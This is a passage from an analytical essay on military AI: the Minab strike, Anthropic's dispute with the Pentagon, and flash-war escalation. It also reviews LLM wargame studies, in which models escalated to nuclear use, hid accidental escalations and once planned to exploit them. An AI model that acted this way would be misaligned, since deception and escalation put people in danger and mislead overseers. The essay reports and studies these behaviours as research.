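The role of AI in the strike is still in dispute. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. A fixed site like this one would probably have come from target lists the military had built over decades. AI might have caught the mistake, because satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting software, and three sources said officials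 had bypassed them for "expediency".

Bloomberg's September account gave AI a larger role. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The summary's headline goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

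If Bloomberg is right, Maven recommended a target from data that people had failed to update, and someone approved it without checking properly. That resembles the AI adviser whose advice officers stop examining, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it. But a machine did not widen the war at Minab, since the American government had already chosen to bomb Iran.

The aftermath of the strike supports Hendrycks and colleagues more than the strike does. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command tightened its procedures but also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These measures are sensible, and an automatic map check might well have saved the school. But they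 leave officers depending on AI both to propose targets and to catch mistakes.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons need guardrails that do not exist today, so his objection could lapse as the technology improves.

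After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

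Hegseth's concern makes sense only if operations depend on the AI. Dependence could also erode control because the more operations rely on the AI, the more any limit on it looks like a hazard.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the war. The Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role, Klare reports. The government also said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to help carry out strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*. A company that holds back alone loses the business while the armed forces get their AI elsewhere, which puts it in much the same position as a state that holds back alone in the game. Still, a government can object to a supplier setting limits without intending to cross them. In March, Albergotti found no sign that the military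 or Palantir wanted to take people out of targeting altogether.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming does more than the need for speed to push armed forces to delegate decisions to machines. A drone that loses its radio link is useless unless it can carry on alone. Both sides therefore use software that keeps a drone locked on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers it over the last few hundred metres. By the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could also search for and choose targets by itself. If Ukraine's claim about its enemy's drone is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon.

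When Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front were still remotely controlled, and they did not work together as a swarm. Jamming does not always lead to autonomy, because both armies also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in charge and cannot be jammed. Some people who build drones are also wary. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer saw the Minab strike as exposing a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

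### Why commanders hold back

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. One reason is that they fear hitting their own side. In Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Even Altmann and Sauer, who expect an arms race in autonomous weapons, accept that the risk of such accidents at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people as a fail-safe. In terms of the game, these officers subtract a lot for accidents whatever the enemy chooses.

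Officers also want forces that understand the purpose of an order. Scharre notes that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war. People can work out roughly what this vague order means, but he is unsure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. Military institutions are also slow to change, as the cavalry was with tanks. In his view, however, success in battle ultimately decides what they adopt, so an army may stay cautious only until a less cautious one wins.

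The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a deeper reason to expect slow automation in his 2023 essay *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He argues that AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of using data to fill in missing information, but that a decision also requires judgement about which outcomes are better. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. AI succeeds in business where companies have plenty of good data and know what they want. In war, good data is scarce because wars are rare and full of deception, and even people on the same side disagree about their goals.

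Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, including large sets of past cases to learn from, clear feedback, and a task that does not change quickly. He finds that war meets hardly any of them. Armed forces tolerate some error, but not in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. If AI makes war change faster, as many people expect, war will become less suitable for machine learning.

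He also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and in Vietnam their debugging notes hung on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

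Lindsay predicts that automation will go furthest in bureaucratic work such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis, and that it will increase armed forces' need for people. Enemies will feed AI systems false data and move the fighting to places where the systems perform badly. Using robots also doesn't show how much suffering their owner would accept. An enemy that wants to find out may attack civilians, widen the war or drag it out, so quick victories by machines could lead to longer wars.

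Part of Lindsay's argument is now out of date. He wrote that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be, and he called artificial general intelligence science fiction. One of his eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or common sense, but general-purpose models can now handle much of both. He also thought AI was less promising for combat than for office work. Within three years, AI was helping to select targets throughout a major air campaign, though much of that could count as the intelligence analysis he had in mind.

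His points about data and politics have held up much better. The data was wrong at Minab, where American intelligence still treated a school as part of a base. Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) likewise judges that air power failed against Iran even with AI. But one war is limited evidence, and bombing often failed to force a surrender long before AI.

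Lindsay was also right that automation creates a need for capable people, but if staff cuts contributed to the strike on the school, the Pentagon did not act accordingly. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect delegation to go badly than to expect states to avoid it. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", which Hudson says gives the system long-term status.

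## How fast automated systems could escalate a conflict

A flash war requires fast machines on both sides, but not highly intelligent ones. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could help start a nuclear war, partly by speeding up escalation spirals. The term "flash war" draws on the flash crashes of finance, in which trading programs make a stock market fall sharply within minutes. Scharre likened the danger to these crashes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

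### Two swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer describe how such a war might begin. Two states are in a severe political crisis, and each believes war could break out. Both have deployed swarms of armed drones so close together that an attack would take a split second. The software has to respond to any sign of attack by evading or shooting back, because a swarm that waits may not survive. Then a sensor in one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other swarm detects real shots and returns fire. Both are now responding to a real attack, so correcting the original mistake would no longer help.

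A loop of escalation between machines needs autonomous weapons on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, using software trained to look for fuel canisters. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that one drone misjudged its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. This error could not start such a loop because the drones were targeting fuel canisters, not weapons that could return fire.

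As Gubrud feared, each side can test its swarm only against a guess at the other's secret software. If that software has just 20 hidden yes-or-no settings, it has more than a million possible versions. Peacetime encounters would reveal some of these settings, but probably not the ones a government saves for a crisis. Altmann and Sauer add that even without this secrecy, nobody could work out every possible outcome in advance. The same is true of most complex machines, including airliners, but airliner makers have no opponent hiding half of the system from them.

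Altmann and Sauer think that swarms of autonomous weapons would also make a deliberate first strike more tempting, because they are cheap, hard to defend against and carry no crew. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, likewise expects such weapons to reduce crisis stability. A government that fears being struck first has a reason to let its own swarm fire on weaker evidence, which makes the swarm more likely to respond to a glint of sunlight as if it were an attack.

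### A textbook for $23.7 million

Two simple programs have already produced a price spiral that neither owner wanted. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of an out-of-print book about flies listed on Amazon, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91. He explains why in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post collected in the AI Incident Database.

Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and wanted a margin because it would need to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every day (0.9983 × 1.270589).

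At this rate, a price grows tenfold in just under ten rounds, since 1.268 multiplied by itself ten times is about 10.8. Eisen saw the more expensive copy listed at $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds later its price peaked at $23,698,655.93, as this rate predicts. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and the other program lowered its price to $134.97 in response. Starting from $134.97, the price would have taken about 51 days to reach its peak.

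Suppose two such programs controlled weapons, and the numbers measured how much force each side used. At one round a day, the force would take more than nine days to grow tenfold, which is enough time for ministers to telephone each other. At ten rounds a second, it would take one second, and all 51 rounds would take about five. The same reaction rules cause the spiral in both cases and lead to the same level of force, but the faster speed leaves people no chance to stop it.

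Rules that make each response weaker than the attack before it prevent escalation at any speed, but losses can still be large. If each side answers an attack with 80% of the force it has just faced, a mistaken attack by 100 drones brings a reply from 80, then 64, and so on. By the time the fight dies out, the two sides together have used almost 500 drones.

Damping escalation is also harder than it sounds. Suppose both sides try to match each attack exactly, but each overestimates the enemy's last attack by 10%. Force then grows by 21% with each full round, and tenfold in about 12 rounds. Both governments could keep escalating while sincerely believing that their responses were proportionate.

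Unlike prices, weapons run out, so a military spiral must eventually end or move on to other weapons. Some of the states developing swarms also have nuclear weapons.

### Why war has no circuit breaker

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and regained most of it in less than an hour. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) takes this example from a book by Scharre. Trading programs had reacted to each other's moves with no person involved. According to American regulators, prices in a major futures market stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a cent.

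Regulators have improved these automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, since 2010. Altmann and Sauer note that experts still disagree about whether circuit breakers would prevent another large crash. But an exchange can impose a pause because all the trades in its market pass through it and every trader has to accept its rules. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority. Nobody can halt two navies at the same moment or reverse the sinking of a ship.

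A state can build a circuit breaker into its own forces, but the enemy may not stop when those forces do. Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during a lull, even if the other side meant it as an opening for talks. CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, similarly says that people might lose control over how a war ends as well as how it escalates.

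Still, one side can stop a spiral alone if it accepts being hit harder than it hits back until the fighting dies down. If the enemy answers every attack with 1.27 times the force, a state that always replies with less than about 79% of the force it received keeps the product of the two ratios below one, so its attacks and the enemy's shrink with each round. Few generals would recommend this, but it may do the state much less harm than letting the war escalate.

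### Petrov's false alarm

During the Cold War, people with a few minutes to think could stop a conflict from escalating. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and a screen flashed the word "Launch" (World Economic Forum, 2018). Satellites had apparently detected an American missile, and they soon reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

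Petrov had time to apply knowledge that the warning system lacked about what a sensible attacker would do. Altmann and Sauer's scenario can also start with misread sunlight, but people would have less than a second to apply such knowledge.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. He could not launch anything himself, and the leaders above him might also have doubted an attack with only five missiles. His case also doesn't show that people are reliably cautious. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, and another officer might have passed the warning on. No false alarm has ended in a nuclear war, so historians can study only those that ended well. A program could have reached Petrov's conclusion if its designers had required radar confirmation, but they would have had to think of this beforehand, whereas Petrov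 could work it out that night.

A false alarm in the spring of 2026 involved AI but also unfolded at human speed. During the Iran war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the analyst had misidentified the cargo, and American forces came close to boarding.

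In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. The false report still circulated, but preparing to board a ship takes time, and someone can discover the mistake before the boarding party sets out. A weapon that acted on the report automatically would leave no time to discover it.

### Red lines written into software

A government might deliberately take people out of the decision to fire, because a threat is more believable if nobody can back down from it. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses this logic for nuclear launches. Keating describes an earlier paper in which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applies it to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Horowitz imagines that President Kennedy had weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet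 ship that tried to run the American blockade. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they might have been more careful. But Kennedy would have been unable to stop the weapons from firing if a Soviet captain had lost radio contact and sailed on.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which many states use millions of drones to guard hostile borders. AI controls the drones because it coordinates large fleets better than people can. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their defence policies and coding them into the drones. These red lines cover little at first, but the counterattacks are excessive. When one side's fleet retaliates for a violation, it crosses a more serious red line on the other side, which triggers a bigger response. These conflicts multiply until a global war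 kills almost everyone.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility, not a forecast. The early steps repeat the textbook spiral, with a product above one. The last step needs much more than speed, because drones that fight on while people are dying out need fuel, spare parts and replacements. They assume that machines already do much of the mining and manufacturing by then. The leaders in their scenario also have some opportunity to stop. Stopping is difficult in practice, but they also hesitate because reversing the process would look weak to their own voters, and a circuit breaker can't fix that.

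### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, explored such a conflict through a game with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan all had many AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, published an account of the moves later that year.

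China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. China then only watched as American and Japanese ships, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

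Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare against Japanese shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the conflict. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range. The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

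RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game, but this is hard to see in the moves, most of which would take hours or days. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on two other causes. The Americans did not understand what the Chinese AI was trying to do, and attacking machines seemed like a small step to the Chinese players because it killed nobody. Both could plausibly lead to war, though not through the rapid automated escalation of a flash war.

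RAND also found that the likelihood of escalation depended on who made the decisions and who was in danger. Escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could hold back and losing a drone gave little reason to retaliate. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but this difference also let China decide when to escalate while the allies reacted. A state that uses the safer arrangement may therefore conclude that the arrangement is causing it to lose.

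One game cannot show how likely any of this is, since other players might have made different choices. The machines were also hypothetical, so the game tested how people expect such systems to be used more than how the systems would behave. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more reassuring result from crisis games in 2023, which randomly assigned experienced players to different versions. The balance of AI capabilities between the two sides was unlikely to affect how players rated the risk of escalation. But players' sense of risk is a poor guide to what two programs would do to each other in a second, since people can fail to foresee such trouble, as the sellers on Amazon did.

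### How far apart the weapons are

The travel time of missiles and ships limits where a flash war could happen, however fast their computers are. Each strike takes as long as the decision plus the flight. A cruise missile travelling at 250 metres a second needs 400 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. If machines decide in a tenth of a second, ten launches in a row, each in response to the last impact, take about 67 minutes. If people take a minute over each decision, the same sequence takes about 77 minutes. Automating the decisions shortens the sequence by about ten minutes, and either way there is over an hour to call a halt.

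At close range, exchanges are much faster when machines make the decisions. If two drones are 50 metres apart and close at 50 metres a second, the flight takes one second. Ten exchanges then take 11 seconds with machines deciding and just over ten minutes with people deciding. The people would lose the fight long before the ten minutes were up. In cyber operations, an attack takes almost no time to reach its target.

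The Sasakawa Peace Foundation sorts weapons in a similar way. It classes missile defence and automatic responses to cyber or electronic attack as working at machine speed. It considers large swarms and loitering weapons, which circle an area in search of targets, slow enough for people to stay in the loop. Its view of swarms differs from Altmann and Sauer's mostly because of distance. A defender has plenty of warning if a swarm has to cross a strait, but none if opposing swarms already hover side by side.

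Keeping the swarms apart would therefore prevent much of the danger. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit such encounters, but they doubt that states would give up so much military capability. AI may also reduce the distances that give people time to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, described a hypothetical example to Keating. The United States tries to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed missile from very far away, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then picks the quickest alternative, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Because the submarine is so close, China's time to decide whether it is under nuclear attack shrinks from minutes to seconds.

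Designers can also program limits into the weapons, such as a cap on the number of shots, a ban on attacks across a border, or a rule that a battery may intercept missiles but never fire at the launch site. Such limits work even if only one side adopts them, since a side that never returns fire ends the loop. But they are weakest in a crisis, when commanders have the most reason to loosen them. A rival also cannot rely on them, since a state could secretly change the software. The other side may still mistake an interceptor for an attack.

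### From a fast exchange to a slow war

The hour that physical limits give governments helps only if they use it to de-escalate. Suppose automatic cyber defences in two countries attack each other's networks, and within ten seconds one country's air-defence radars stop working. Nobody has fired a shot, and the government has time to think, but it cannot tell whether the radars malfunctioned or were disabled in preparation for an air raid. Its aircraft are now easy targets on the ground, so it sends them into the air. The other side sees this, and a slower escalation begins with people in charge of every step.

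Laird describes a nuclear version of this, set around 2030. After a Russian invasion in the Baltic region, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may believe that NATO is preparing to disarm it, and may use nuclear weapons while it still can. Swarms would make this danger develop faster, but ordinary bombers could also cause it.

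A wargame that Keating played at Stanford University's Hoover Institution followed the same pattern. His team acted as Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan and had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships in the region. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. At that accuracy, if its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of classifying 20 ships and aircraft without a mistake. The team required a person to give the final order to fire, but the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. People then escalated the crisis, with joint patrols by American ships and the Taiwanese navy and talk of a formal alliance.

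The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show how likely one would be. Real cyberattacks suggest that governments often don't retaliate militarily for such events. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from its apparent target in Ukraine to companies around the world within hours, faster than anyone could contain it. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The governments concerned responded with sanctions and criminal charges. But none of them was in a military crisis with Russia of the kind that Altmann and Sauer describe, and no country's air defences had stopped working.

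### Whether more intelligence would help

A more intelligent system might have avoided the textbook price spiral easily. Any person or current language model that saw the price could tell that something was wrong. Similarly, a capable military system might recognise sunlight, notice that both sides' responses were growing, and propose a pause. It could also do this at machine speed, faster than any human fail-safe.

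Even a system that judges the facts well needs a rule for when to act on them. Suppose a swarm detects a possible attack and estimates the probability p that it is real. If it holds fire during a real attack, its owner loses the swarm, a harm the owner rates at 10. If it fires at a false alarm, it starts an unwanted fight, which the owner rates at 40. Firing then does less expected harm when 10p is greater than 40(1 − p), or when p is above 80%. If the owner rates an unwanted fight at only 5, the threshold falls to one-third. Greater intelligence improves the estimate of p, but the threshold depends on ratings that a government chose beforehand, perhaps to look tough.

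Time also limits how accurate the estimate can be. If the enemy can destroy the swarm in one second, and ruling out a false alarm takes two, even a superhuman system has to decide whether to fire before it has enough evidence. If two opposing systems could each infer that the other faced the same deadline, both might be more likely to fire first. Superhuman AI would help more if governments used it earlier, to foresee this situation and keep the swarms apart.

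A system's goals could also lead it to escalate. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, told Keating that an AI optimised for predefined goals may overlook chances to de-escalate even when it has no technical fault. A more capable version would pursue the same goals more effectively. Some AI models have escalated readily when researchers put them in charge of simulated countries. League and Dawson (2026) ran such a simulation with two nuclear-armed rivals and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why this happens. Designers can rewrite the models' instructions if those are the cause, but if the models learned to escalate from what people have written about war, making them more intelligent may not remove the tendency.

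## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers test how AI models judge the use of force by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes the best-known test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He ran a tournament in which three leading models played the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The rules partly explain that figure, but they don't explain all of the models' behaviour.

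### Payne's nuclear tournament

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two countries has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. Depending on the scenario, they fight over mineral deposits, the loyalty of allies or the survival of a government.

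Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will actually do. Both sides move at the same time. Each has 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten are nuclear, starting with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" and ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

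Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. That level begins with a small strike on a military target. In 76% of all games, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The only game that stayed below nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond the opening announcement in 40 turns.

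The models sometimes de-escalated by fighting less hard, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves.

The scoring in Payne's game discourages concessions. Territory shifts towards whichever side picks the more escalatory option, and a large enough lead wins, so a side that concedes loses ground and gains nothing. In 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. The game awards no points for such a deal. Still, a leader who is losing a border region might reasonably give it up to avoid a nuclear war, and no model did so in 21 games.

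The 95% is also easy to misread. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or higher at most 11% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the games are long. An average game contains about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear, about 96% of games would include at least one nuclear choice. Payne's count also includes two options that threaten cities without striking them, because they rank above a small strike. One choice in ten is still a frightening rate for nuclear weapons, but the models usually chose something else.

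### What a deadline does

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, and 12 had to end within 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

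In the contest over minerals, whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical strike and won. Its opponents were slow to expect such moves. In two games, just before GPT-5.2's final move destroyed Gemini's country, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down.

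Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. In one of those scenarios, the player reads that the side that strikes first will probably survive, and in another, that defeat means the end of its government. A model might escalate because of either statement, however many turns it has.

A much simpler experiment avoids this problem. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, until one attacked or ten rounds had passed. The payoffs form the same prisoner's dilemma that rival states face over delegation, with attacking in place of delegating. War broke out in 65% of games when the players didn't know about the ten-round limit, and in all of them when they did.

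Game theory predicts this collapse. Both sides should attack in round ten because no future cooperation is left to protect. Restraint in round nine therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chupilkin also found that adding a third player raised the share of wars to 81%, and that letting two players exchange public messages lowered it to 42.5%, although their promises weren't binding.

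Knowing when the game will end is therefore enough to make models more warlike. Real crises seldom have a last round, but they do have ultimatums, such as the one that gave Serbia 48 hours to answer Austria-Hungary in July 1914. It is less clear that the models judged badly, because attacking is the better move under the payoffs in Chupilkin's game, and a player who only wants to win Payne's mineral contest has little reason to hold back on turn 15. The failure to foresee GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is better evidence of poor judgement, because it was a mistake by the game's own standards.

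### Accidents nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. A model could have used its next public statement to explain that it had not meant to escalate, but none did. In a game against itself, Gemini planned to exploit the impression of recklessness that an accident had made.

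The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. The assumption had some basis, since at least 85% of nuclear moves were deliberate. A move that went further than the rival had announced would have been a better sign of an accident. But Claude went further than it had announced in at least 60% of its more escalatory moves, so its accidents looked like its normal play. If a state often bluffs or deceives, other states will assume its accidents are deliberate.

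Payne's models had a whole turn to explain a mistake but did not, which is the more worrying result. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two drone swarms, by contrast, a mistake leads to war because nobody has time to explain it.

The accidents also distort the results because they only ever increase escalation, whereas real accidents can also prevent an attack, as when a missile fails to launch or an order never arrives. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Each game then ended, so GPT-5.2 could not explain. Only Gemini started an all-out war on purpose. Payne acknowledges this, but the forum post objects that his overall figures still count accidents as the models' choices.

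### Earlier games and human players

Payne was following two studies from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in a calm situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack, with ten runs of each. All the models escalated early on, and none de-escalated during a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on people's ratings of its answers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but that most of the models occasionally took violent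 actions, sometimes suddenly.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but how aggressive depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion. In these discussions, the team members barely responded to each other. The models also could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

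The National Security Institute at George Mason University got the opposite result in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* reports that the people kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

Payne's simulation had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons under his rules. He calls the models' rates remarkably high by historical standards, but he is comparing a game with real crises, in which leaders could have lost real cities. People also escalated in RAND's wargame, and League and Dawson point out that wargames generally give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action.

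### Fifty words of instructions

Instructing models not to escalate may make them less likely to do so. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this on the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with less safety training than most, and ran each variation ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With no changes, the average score per country was 6.37.

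Elbaum and Panter first lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the score by 38%, and setting it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They then tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. A summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Having the model first write private notes on how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered it by 28%. When the notes had to be about de-escalation, the score fell by 57% and there were no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten unmodified games.

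From this, Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs of one small model are limited evidence for that conclusion. The simulated countries also kept escalating over the 14 days, though more slowly. The researchers did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A government that thinks caution loses wars could leave the extra instruction out.

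A few words can probably make a model more aggressive, not just calmer. League and Dawson saw something like this in three versions of a simulated border dispute. In the first, each side set its own goals, and they avoided war despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and they again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, that side also received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

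League and Dawson suspect that goals cause the escalation more than anything in the models does. But they ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne had given players a menu to choose from, and they do not know which of these differences from his game mattered.

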